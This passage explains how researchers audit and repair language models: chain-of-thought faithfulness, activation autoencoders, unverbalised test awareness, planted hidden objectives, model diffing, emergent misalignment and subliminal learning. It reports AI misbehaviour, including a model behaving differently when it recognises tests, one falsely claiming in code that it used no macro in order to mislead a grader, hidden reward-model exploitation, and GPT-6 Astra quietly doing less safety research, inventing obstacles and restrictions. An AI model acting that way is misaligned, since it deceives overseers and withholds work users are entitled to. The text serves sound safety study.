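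These rates also depend on the method used to classify the reasoning. When Young applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. On hints that gave a user's opinion, two of the classifiers agreed hardly more often than chance. Classification is difficult partly because a model may mention a hint and then ignore it, or work out an answer and mention the hint only as confirmation. A gap of a few points between two models is therefore weak evidence that one is more faithful.

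Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tested whether models mention written hints and subtler cues that influence their answers. They asked models which of two objects in a photograph was closer to the camera, and pushed them towards one answer with a written hint, a change in the order of the options, or a thicker box around one object. Models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning mentioned these cues far more often than other models, whose rate was close to zero however strongly the cue affected them. But even the models trained with reinforcement learning mentioned visual cues less often than written ones.

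Balasubramanian and colleagues also found that models sometimes reasoned correctly towards one answer in their chain of thought and then abruptly gave the other. A reader who notices such a jump can suspect a hidden influence without knowing what it is. Hidden influences are harder to detect in the loan and hiring decisions where models never mentioned race or religion, because each explanation was coherent.

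An incomplete chain of thought can still be useful for monitoring. A model that needs many steps to plan something harmful may have to write some of them down, even if it omits a minor influence on a multiple-choice answer. Chains of thought may be becoming less useful for monitoring, since GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. However, OpenAI cautions that its evidence that such models could evade monitors comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade them. It also says it has seen no sign of reasoning hidden inside ordinary-looking text.

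### Splitting activations into features

Researchers can examine a model's activations instead of relying on what it writes. Interpreting the neurons one at a time is difficult because each usually responds to several unrelated things, and a concept usually involves many of them.

A sparse autoencoder is a smaller network that researchers train to describe the activations of the model they are inspecting. It learns many features, each a direction in the space of activations. To rebuild an activation, it computes a strength for each feature, multiplies the features by their strengths and adds the results. One part of its loss measures the difference between the rebuilt activation and the original. The other part typically grows with the total strength of the features, which pushes the network to use few of them.

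Suppose a layer has two neurons and their activation is (3, 4). The autoencoder has three features, A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the activation exactly as 3 × A + 4 × B, with a total strength of 7, or as 5 × C, with a total strength of 5. The second description has the lower loss, so training favours it. A researcher then looks at the texts on which C is strongest. If they are all about chocolate, the researcher labels C "chocolate", although neither neuron stands for chocolate by itself.

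Real autoencoders have many thousands of features, and the accuracy of each feature's label depends on the person or model that wrote it. The autoencoder also rebuilds activations imperfectly, and it may lack a feature for a concept that was rare in its training text. An auditor who finds no suspicious feature therefore can't conclude that the audited model has no suspicious concept.

### Turning activations into text

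*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a method that explains activations in ordinary prose instead of a list of features. It uses two modified copies of the language model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives one activation and writes a few short paragraphs. The second, the reconstructor, tries to reconstruct the activation from those paragraphs alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser when the reconstruction is close.

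The researchers first train both copies on text summaries that another model wrote, because the verbaliser otherwise produces nonsense. They score the reconstruction on a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect. The score was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after this first stage and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training.

To test whether the paragraphs describe something the model uses, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, complete a rhyming couplet about someone who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". At the end of the first line, the verbaliser's text already mentioned a rabbit, and the model ended the second line with "rabbit". The researchers then changed the rabbit to a mouse in the verbaliser's text, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then ended the couplet with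 "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

The method also helped explain a real fault in Opus 4.6, which sometimes ignored the results of its tools. In one case, the researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The verbaliser's text suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it used the calculator. A separate method that traces how features influence an answer supported this.

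### When a model recognises a test

The most consequential finding concerned safety tests. In one, Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, and the test measures whether the model blackmails the engineer. In one run, it did not, and its reasoning contained no suspicion that the situation was artificial. But the verbaliser's text for that run included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

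Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often this happens. They had the verbaliser describe the activations at 50 random positions in each response, and counted the response as showing test awareness if another model found signs of it in any of the 50 descriptions. The rate exceeded 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never expressed any awareness in its own words. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives rates of 16% for a test of destructive actions during coding and 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% for real conversations.

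The true rates could be higher or lower. The method checks 50 descriptions per response, so a false alarm in one description out of 1,000 would wrongly flag about 5% of responses. The method can also miss awareness. In the blackmail test, it flagged fewer responses than openly mentioned a test, probably because 50 positions are a small part of a long response. The researchers therefore use the figures to compare tests, not to estimate the probability that the model believes it is being tested.

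The researchers could not observe the belief directly, so they changed the conditions and checked whether the measured rate moved as expected. The rate rose when they shifted the model's activations in a direction associated with tests, and fell when they shifted them the other way. They also rewrote test questions to look like real requests. For instance, they turned a formal chemistry problem into a message from someone who had just made a compound in a laboratory. The rate stayed the same or fell in all 11 evaluations they rewrote, although some of the differences were too small to rule out chance.

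The UK's AI Security Institute found something similar without looking inside the model. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institute asked two models after each interaction whether it had been a test. Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Yet Opus 4.6 mentioned a test unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Someone who tracked only the unprompted mentions would have concluded that awareness was falling.

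Recognising tests matters because a test is evidence about real use only if the model behaves the same way in both. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the tasks it takes to be real and in none of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 26% of the test cases, the measured rate will be about 1.5%, close to the true rate. If it recognises 90%, the measured rate will be 0.2%. If it recognises all of them, 1,000 tests will produce no failures, and the rule of three will give an upper bound of 0.3%, although the model fails on 2% of real tasks. More tests of the same kind would push the bound further below the true rate.

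It is less clear whether models behave better when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes conflicting results. One group found that stated awareness of being tested had little effect on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. Another found that it made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests on a safety benchmark, and a third found that reasoning about being tested made models less likely to act covertly. A model that has learned from documents about how people design safety tests can also score as safer without mentioning a test.

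Newer models also show signs of recognising when they are being tested. Apollo Research found such signs in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's responses when the model reasoned at length, according to the news site Forkast. OpenAI accepts that seeing no failures in its own tests does not establish that Astra is reliable in other settings.

### How far the readings can be trusted

Verbalisers can produce false claims. Given a text about Korean history, one produced the claim that the text mentioned a particular historical source when it did not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims were common and did not become rarer with training. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and a claim that recurred at several nearby positions was more likely to be true. An auditor can check a claim about the text by reading it, but has no comparable way to check a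 claim about what the model suspects or intends.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, trace the problem to the reward. A description earns a high score if the reconstructor can tell which activation it belongs to, so a false description can score well. Similarly, a visitor told to look for "the red house" on a street of white houses will find the right one even if it is orange.

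In an experiment in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the true description of an activation beat descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. But against equally fluent versions of itself with one, two or four false claims, it won only 56% to 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) propose a different reward, based on all the activations that fit a description instead of a single best guess. This reward slowed the growth of false claims during training in three families of models.

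Researchers can also test the descriptions on questions with known answers. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, a small language model, essays by writers with nine different native languages. The model named the writer's native language more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the essay itself. The descriptions brought out knowledge that the model did not use when asked directly. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the essays alone, so this advantage may shrink as models improve.

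Descriptions were less useful for finding the cause of an error. Bazzani and Mossing showed the small model 30 questions with a black square beside the correct option, then one with the square beside a wrong option. When the model got the last question wrong, they asked it again without the square to check whether the square had caused the mistake. Another model then tried to infer the cause from the descriptions. A better design improved results on most of their other tasks but not on this one, and training beyond the first 100 of 500 rounds did not help either.

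The same difficulty appears with ordinary prompts. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a test in which a language model reads another model's conversation and predicts whether changing the prompt would alter that model's behaviour. The predictor can also consult a natural-language autoencoder or an activation oracle, a model that answers questions about activations. Bazzani and Mossing report that these tools did not improve the predictions over reading the conversation alone. This is a serious limit for validation, because whoever approves a model needs to know what it will do with untried inputs. Running the changed prompt shows its effect directly, but only for one prompt at a time.

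Donnelly and colleagues built a model to find out whether other methods can detect that a model has recognised a test without saying so. Their model puts the sign § in its answer when it recognises a test but rarely mentions the test in its reasoning, so researchers know from each answer whether the model recognised one. The sign appeared in its answers to 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions, and to 14.8% of real users' messages. The researchers tried ten linear probes (weighted sums of activations that separate two kinds of example), 22 versions of a method that translates activations into likely words, and activation oracles. None of these reliably predicted when the sign would appear.

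That experiment did not include natural-language autoencoders. The researchers had also fitted every detector to the original model, before they trained it to use the sign, so some of the failures may come from differences between the original and trained models. But the cues that revealed the tests were obvious, so the task should have been easier than most.

### Searching for faults that researchers planted

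For most models, nobody has a full list of faults to check an audit against. Researchers therefore plant a fault in a model and ask people who don't know what it is to find it. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), the planted fault was a hidden objective to get high scores from the reward model, which grades answers during training. The model had learned of 52 invented flaws in reward models, including a preference for recipes with chocolate, and its answers exploited them.

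Four teams looked for the objective, and three found it. On the fastest team, one researcher found it in 90 minutes by using a sparse autoencoder to identify features that became active when a prompt mentioned an AI with concerning behaviours. Those features led the researcher to training documents about the invented flaws. The team that failed was the only one without access to the training data.

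The autoencoder was less essential than this suggests. Anthropic later found that a search engine for the training data located the relevant documents equally well when given the same prompt. The autoencoder did better when the researchers started from a symptom, such as a chocolate omelette recipe the model had written. Searching for the recipe returned other recipes, but the features active while the model wrote it included one about flaws in reward models. Switching such features off and on showed that they caused the model to add chocolate.

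A later trial withheld the training data and replaced the human teams with an AI auditor. Anthropic reports that the auditor found the hidden objective in 12% to 15% of attempts with natural-language autoencoders, compared with less than 3% with other tools. The autoencoder had to be applied to the right layer, and an auditor looking for an unknown fault doesn't know which layer that is. At a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, its descriptions included individual habits but not the objective behind them.

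Results from one planted fault may not apply to others, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours. The behaviours include flattery, invented citations, a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and praise given only to Anthropic's researchers. Asking a model about its behaviour usually produces a denial. An AI auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools and submitted ten guesses each time. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right.

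The auditor could always chat with the model. Some tools also let the auditor write the first words of the model's answer (prefilling), have the model write the user's next message instead of a reply (user sampling), or have it continue raw text outside any conversation (text completion). Improved versions of these tools used another model to generate many varied prompts for the auditor.

| Tools | Successful attempts |
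|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and the basic versions of the three tools | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Chat and improved prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat and improved user sampling | 53.2% |
| Chat and improved text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and activations shifted towards honesty | 22.3% |

In their March 2026 summary, Sheshadri and colleagues give success rates of about 37% for chat alone and more than 50% for the best tools. Chat was enough to find behaviours that appear in almost every answer, such as flattery, but often failed to find those that need a trigger.

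The best tools were all black-box, but white-box tools helped with some models. For example, in one of the models that were sceptical of laws regulating AI, the auditor found this behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. With each of two improved black-box tools, it found the behaviour in 15. None of the white-box tools helped the auditor find the special treatment of Anthropic's researchers. Improved user sampling did, because the model, writing as the user, introduced itself as someone from Anthropic.

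How a model had learned its behaviour greatly affected the success rate. Half the models had learned from documents describing the behaviour, and half from example conversations demonstrating it. Improved text completion succeeded in more than 80% of attempts on the models trained on documents. On the hardest models trained on conversations, nine of the 12 added tools gave worse results than chat alone, and none raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

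The auditor often failed to use good evidence. It never tried basic text completion in two-thirds of the attempts that offered it. One model hard-coded the expected answers to programming problems, and a sparse autoencoder listed features related to the format of programming competitions, but the auditor followed up with general questions about puzzles. Shifting activations towards honesty made the audits worse because models then reported faults they did not have, and the auditor pursued them. The auditor was Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards, so a stronger one might make better use of the evidence.

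### Comparing a model with its base

Many organisations fine-tune a model that somebody else trained. If they have the original, they can look for what changed, which is a much smaller task than working out what the whole model does. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a 2026 study, tests two ways to find these changes in the AuditBench models.

The white-box method subtracts the original weights from the new ones to get a table of differences for each part of the network, then keeps only the strongest pattern in each table. For example, a table with the rows (4, 2) and (2, 1) contains a single pattern, because the first row is twice the second. The changes that produced the hidden behaviours were concentrated in these strongest patterns. The method greatly improved detection in models that had learned from documents, but hardly helped with those that had learned from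 example conversations.

The black-box method compares the probabilities that two models give to each possible next word. A word whose probability rises tenfold, from 0.1% in the original model to 1% after fine-tuning, would still appear only once in 100 answers, so a tester could easily miss it. The method amplifies such differences until the words appear in the text. It matched the white-box results, and it also worked without the original model when the researchers used a model with safety instructions as the reference.

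Comparing a fine-tuned model with the original can reveal only what fine-tuning changed. If a hospital fine-tunes a language model that has a bias from pretraining, both versions may have the bias, and the difference in bias between them will then be close to zero.

### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that fine-tuning a model for one narrow purpose changes a small and fairly readable part of its activations. A natural fault may instead develop gradually and have no single source. GPT-4o's sycophancy, for example, probably came from several training changes that each looked harmless. The three successful teams in the 2025 study also benefited from a small set of documents that explained the whole fault, and Anthropic warns that auditors can't expect to find such documents in practice.

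Planted faults are harder to find than natural ones in another respect. The AuditBench models output denials when questioned about their behaviour, whereas anyone who tries the right input can see most natural faults. ChatGPT's users could see its flattery, and the hospital that used the health-care software had access to its scores. A search for hidden objectives would have helped little in either case. The hospital software predicted cost accurately, as its developers intended, so its internals would have contained nothing suspicious.

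Some faults that nobody planted do involve something a model leaves unsaid. During training, Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, received a task that prohibited macros (small programs that automate steps). It used one anyway and added a line to its code saying it had not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the verbaliser's text described this line as a way to mislead whoever graded the task, although the model had written nothing about a grader. The contradiction was already visible in the code, and the verbaliser's text added a likely reason for it.

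Trials with planted faults also leave out models without faults. Every AuditBench model has a hidden behaviour, and the auditor always submits ten guesses, so the success rates don't measure how often an auditor raises a false alarm. If few real models have a hidden fault, false alarms could greatly outnumber correct reports, as in the welfare applications example.

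## Tracing a fault to its cause in training and repairing it

Unlike the library program, a trained model has no single faulty line that a developer can change to remove a fault. An update that corrects one output shifts many parameters at once, so it affects other outputs as well.

In the lender's model, for example, a steady income has a weight of 0.7 and a savings account has a weight of 0.3. The model approves a loan when its output is at least 0.6. Suppose the lender learns that applicants with a steady income but no savings rarely repay, and trains the model further on that case alone, with the input (1, 0), the target 0 and the same learning rate of 0.5.

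| Stage | Weights | Income only | Both | Savings only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | (0.7, 0.3) | 0.7, approve | 1, approve | 0.3, refuse |
| After one update | (0.35, 0.3) | 0.35, refuse | 0.65, approve | 0.3, refuse |
| After two updates | (0.175, 0.3) | 0.175, refuse | 0.475, refuse | 0.3, refuse |
| After long training on "income only" and "both" | (0, 1) | 0, refuse | 1, approve | 1, approve |

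One update corrects the fault, but a second makes the model refuse applicants with both features, who have always repaid. If the lender instead trains the model on both cases until it fits them, the model decides both correctly. But it now also approves people with savings and no income, whom it used to refuse, and the lender has no records of such people from which to judge whether that is wise.

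Nobody can draw up such a table for a network with billions of weights. Developers would therefore like to find and remove whatever in training caused a fault. Training-opacity makes that cause hard to find, but there are ways to estimate it.

### Estimating the influence of one example

The direct way to find out what a training example contributed is to remove it, retrain the model and compare the outputs. Doing this for every example would take as many training runs as there are examples, which *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) calls typically infeasible. An influence function estimates the result without retraining. It calculates how the best weights would move if one example counted slightly less in the loss, and from this how the output would move. For a model with one weight and N training examples, the estimate is:

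change in the weight ≈ (gradient of the removed example's loss ÷ curvature) ÷ N

The curvature is the rate at which the slope of the average loss changes as the weight changes. Suppose a model outputs the same number, w, for every input, and its three training targets are 1, 2 and 6. With half the squared error as the loss, the best w is their average, 3. The estimated effect of removing the 6 is the gradient of its loss, 3 − 6 = −3, divided by the curvature, which is 1 here, and by the number of examples, 3. This gives a change of −1, so w should fall to 2. Retraining on the other two targets gives 1.5. The estimate is poor because one example in three is a large share of the data. With 300 examples, it would be within 0.4% of the true change.

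In a model with many weights, the curvature is a table with an entry for every pair of weights. For a billion weights, the table would have 10^18 entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The usual derivation also assumes that there is a single best setting of the weights and that training reached it. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) calls this unrealistic for deep learning. An alternative, unrolled differentiation, follows the actual training run and calculates how giving one example less weight would have changed every later update. It tends to be more accurate but needs more computing resources.

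Either method can give different answers for two runs on the same data, because the examples that most influence a network depend partly on its random starting weights. If a developer removes an example, retrains and gets a different output, the change may be due to the missing example or to chance.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore try to predict how removing a training example would change the spread of outputs over many runs. In a small test on artificial data, they found one example whose removal moved the average output only modestly but made outputs vary much more between runs. A method based only on averages would have rated that example unimportant. *f-INE* (2025) also allows for randomness. Over three training runs, its scores for the same example varied 64% less, relative to their size, than those of an older method called LESS.

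Ilyas and Engstrom's *MAGIC* (2025) instead avoids the randomness of training by predicting how one specific model, with the same starting weights and order of data, would have behaved if the data had been different. The method calculates a metagradient, a gradient taken through the entire training run. Each entry measures how much one output would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains that a single metagradient can be used to predict the effect of removing any set of examples, and that these predictions were almost perfect in earlier tests. For one test image from a standard set of small images, calculating the metagradient took about three to five times as much computation as training the model.

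A harder test produced mixed results. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained language models of 86 million and 152 million parameters on web text and on arithmetic in four formats. They used MAGIC to score blocks of training text, then removed sets of blocks, retrained the models, and compared the predicted order of the effects with the actual order. On their scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

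The calculation failed over the smaller model's full run of 30,518 updates. The metagradient grew by at least 0.4% per update, which compounds to a factor of more than 10^50, and 45% of the scores overflowed the computer's number format. Capping the growth produced usable scores, but their agreement with retraining was only about 0.2, compared with 0.86 to 0.99 over windows of 100 updates in the larger model.

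Even accurate scores applied only to the run they came from. With another seed, batch size or update rule, the ranking of the same blocks correlated at most 0.09 with the original. Patterns across the four formats did repeat. In a separate experiment, Lee and colleagues continued training the larger model without any worked examples, and it solved none of 200 test problems. It solved 148 when they instead removed the same number of random blocks. Part of this difference probably arose because the test problems had the same format as the worked examples. A developer can therefore identify the kind of data that matters more reliably than the individual document. Two investigations that OpenAI published in 2026 worked at this coarser level, comparing reward signals and whole datasets.

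### How goblins spread through ChatGPT

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. The company checked the model's answers for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175% since the launch and the use of "gremlin" 52%. Nobody was alarmed, because a single "little goblin" in an answer is harmless.

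The words became much more frequent with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis traced most of the goblin mentions to one setting. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, "Nerdy", had a system prompt with instructions to use playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. The average Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions as the average response without that personality.

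The prompt could explain some of this, but not why the habit kept growing from one model to the next. OpenAI suspected its training and used Codex, its coding assistant, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets, it gave higher scores to outputs containing either word.

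This did not explain the goblins in ordinary conversations, where the Nerdy reward had never applied. OpenAI tracked how often the model used the words during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion, although the rate without the prompt started much lower. The updates that made goblins more likely with the prompt had changed weights that the model also uses without it.

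Training on the model's own writing then reinforced the habit. Developers often reuse a model's outputs as fine-tuning examples. Outputs that mentioned goblins had earned high rewards, so the model produced more of them. Some became fine-tuning examples, and training on those made the words even more likely. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

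OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered the creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone knew the cause. It never had a Nerdy option, yet it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction not to mention them to the prompt that Codex gives the model. For users who like the goblins, it also published a command that starts Codex without that instruction, which shows that the habit is still in the weights.

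The evidence for the cause is good but circumstantial, because OpenAI doesn't describe a comparison run that differed only in the Nerdy reward. The investigation was unusually easy because a computer can count a rare word in millions of answers without anyone having to judge whether each answer is correct.

### Why GPT-6 Astra did less on safety research

A fault that OpenAI reported on 4 November 2026 was harder to trace. Since August, some of its researchers had noticed that GPT-6 Astra worked badly on safety research. It added unnecessary preliminary steps, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that did not exist. One project made no progress for days, then moved quickly once the researcher switched to another model, according to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, an account of the report by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

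To measure the problem, OpenAI wrote two versions of each of a set of coding tasks. The code was technically identical, but the names, comments and documentation presented the work as either safety research or research into making models more capable. OpenAI used a hidden list of items to score how much of the work the model had done. Astra completed about 10% of the items in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

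OpenAI then left out various runs to see what accounted for the gap:

| Runs included | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All runs | 6 |
| Excluding open refusals | 5 |
| Also excluding runs whose reasoning stated a decision to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also excluding runs whose reasoning expressed even brief ethical doubt | 0.75 |

Open refusals therefore explain little of the gap. Most of it is associated with ethical doubt, but that does not prove that doubt caused the poor work. The doubts may have arisen mainly in tasks where Astra would have done badly anyway. Leaving those runs out would then shrink the gap even if doubt had no effect on the work.

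The same pattern appeared in ordinary work at the company. Astra's reasoning contained a decision to withhold help without telling the user in 0.25% of safety requests, compared with 0.11% of requests for capabilities research. It expressed ethical doubt in 7.9% of the safety requests and 2.9% of the capabilities requests. The newsletter thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that the 0.25% may be a lower bound, since most of the gap in the coding test remained even when the reasoning stated no such decision.

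OpenAI next found that the gap was close to zero at the start of reinforcement learning and grew to 6 points by the end, which suggested that something in that stage had caused it. One possible cause was a grader that supplied rewards. In certain tests, it scored secretly reduced help higher than either an open refusal or a complete job. But OpenAI could not establish that this grader had caused the behaviour in Astra.

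OpenAI also examined the fine-tuning data. Training on one dataset made a model more likely to invent restrictions on its permissions and to stop work on safety grounds, but further experiments did not show that the dataset alone could explain Astra's behaviour. OpenAI then subtracted from Astra's weights the change that training on this dataset produces. Astra then completed more of the safety work, and the gap disappeared.

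This result is compatible with other explanations, so OpenAI has not established that the dataset caused the fault. Suppose a model holds back work whenever some internal quantity exceeds 3, and the dataset and the rest of training each raise that quantity by 2. The dataset alone would not produce the fault, but subtracting either contribution would remove it. Subtracting weights is also not part of normal training, so the result does not show what would have happened if OpenAI had left the dataset out from the start.

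Researchers also disagreed about how to describe the fault. OpenAI found no sign in Astra's reasoning of a strategy to hide its abilities or obstruct safety research. It considers excessive caution the simplest explanation, but cannot rule out motives that do not appear in the reasoning. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, thinks safety research resembles the requests that models learn to refuse, but not closely enough to trigger an outright refusal. The researcher Neel Nanda objected that an aligned model would tell the user it did not want to help. Whichever view is right, a researcher may conclude that a method does not work when the model has done only part of the job.

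### Broad changes from narrow training

The goblins spread beyond the setting in which training had rewarded them, and much more serious behaviour can spread in a similar way. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security holes and found that it then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 questions with wrong answers from one subject at a time, such as health, law or car maintenance, then tested it on 44 unrelated prompts. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Models trained on correct advice did not give such answers.

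To find out why, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to look for features that became more active after the bad training. One, which they labelled "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Shifting the original model's activations towards this feature produced malicious answers, and shifting a misaligned model's activations away from it suppressed them. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many kinds of character from its pretraining text, and that making a villainous one more active is an easy way to lower the loss on bad car advice. The model then also gives harmful advice on other subjects, such as recommending bank robbery.

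Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced similar features in open models back to a million web documents. The closest matches included stories about villains and domination. This supports the explanation, but *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the question as contested. Other explanations for the spread are the intentions that the training data imply and properties of the training process.

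The effect is also less general than the first results suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Three more showed it with one random seed but not the other. A developer who fine-tuned one of those three once and saw no harm could get a different result with another seed.

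A dataset can cause misalignment even if only part of it is bad. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were wrong, or when 75% of the code was insecure. The "toxic persona" feature was already more active with 5% bad data, when the model still gave no malicious answers in the test. Monitoring this feature could therefore give early warning, although the researchers knew which fault they were looking for.

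### Traits that pass through numbers

A reviewer can recognise bad car advice by reading it, but Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can also pick up a trait from data that show no trace of it. They called this subliminal learning. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues investigated when it happens. They told one copy of a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to love a certain animal and had it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They kept only the outputs that consisted entirely of numbers and separators, and fine-tuned a fresh copy on 10,000 of these. Then they asked the new copy questions such as what its favourite animal was.

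When the first copy preferred wolves, the new copy mentioned a wolf in up to 50.4% of its answers, compared with 8.9% before the training. Nobody could have predicted this by reading the numbers it was trained on. The first copy's preference had slightly changed which digits it chose, and the easiest way to make the new copy match those digits also made it more likely to say "wolf".

The effect was fragile. The researchers used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute because it leaves the original weights alone and trains a correction built from a limited number of patterns. The rate of wolf answers was 20.8% with 8 patterns, peaked at 50.4% with 32, and fell to 10.3% with 512. For the animals tested, the effect disappeared when training could change all the weights. With 32 patterns, the rate also dropped from 50.4% to 12.9% when the researchers left out the system prompt that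 the model had received during training.

Subliminal learning is therefore an unreliable way for a fault to spread, but developers cannot dismiss it. Many organisations use LoRA because it is cheap, and they often train and run a model with the same system prompt. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in GPT-4o, using OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI does not disclose how that service works, so Nief and colleagues could test their explanation only on open models.

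### Repairs and their side effects

The fastest complete repair is to roll back to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic GPT-4o in about a day. A rollback also undoes the update's improvements and brings back any faults the earlier version had. It requires a recent version without the fault. The mentions of goblins had increased over several model generations, so rolling back far enough to remove them would have meant giving up months of progress.

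An instruction is quick to add and easy to remove, but it leaves the weights unchanged, and the model may follow it only in some contexts. Instructions against discrimination worked on simple résumé tests but failed when the prompts included realistic details about the employer. An instruction can also make a different fault worse. When OpenAI told Astra to be careful, the gap between safety research and other work grew by 50%.

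Filtering the training data removes a cause of a fault if the developer knows what to remove. OpenAI could search for "goblin" and "troll", but most uses of "frog" turned out to be legitimate, and a filter that deleted every mention of a creature would have removed useful examples. A filter for words or topics would find nothing in the number sequences that made a model favour wolves. Filtering also doesn't change a model that has already been trained, so the developer has to train again.

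Editing a model's weights or activations avoids a new training run. Subtracting one dataset's effect closed Astra's gap, but other behaviours depend on the same weights, and a test of safety research would not detect changes in those behaviours. Such edits may also repair only part of the fault. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a version of Llama-3.3-70B that gave misaligned answers 40.7% of the time after training on risky financial advice, compared with none before. Shifting its activations towards honesty raised its score on an honesty test above the original model's, but it still gave misaligned answers at least 20.8% of the time.

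A developer can also fine-tune the faulty model on good examples. Wang and colleagues needed only about 120 examples of secure code to remove nearly all the malicious answers from a model that had learned from insecure code. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked almost as well, but the model remained more likely to write insecure code, as its bad training had taught it to.

Later work gives more reason for caution about such quick repairs. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples also seemed to realign models at once, but the length of the answers explained most of the effect. When the researchers equalised the lengths, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study of three repairs that made misaligned answers rarer, though they still appeared in particular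 contexts, some of them entirely harmless. A developer who tested such a model only with the usual questions would think the repair had succeeded.

Preventing a fault may be easier than repairing it. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models throughout fine-tuning and found that the models learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned. In five of the seven cases where misalignment appeared, they could stop training early enough to avoid it and still keep at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. In the other two, stopping in time kept 75% and 87%. But they knew which fault to test for at every stage, and a developer who doesn't know this will have no reason to prefer an earlier copy.

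Retraining from an early stage gives the developer the most control over the cause of a fault, but it costs far more than the other repairs and gives the least control over the model's other behavior. A new run can produce a model with different weaknesses even if the data hardly change, so the developer has to repeat the tests for every other known fault.

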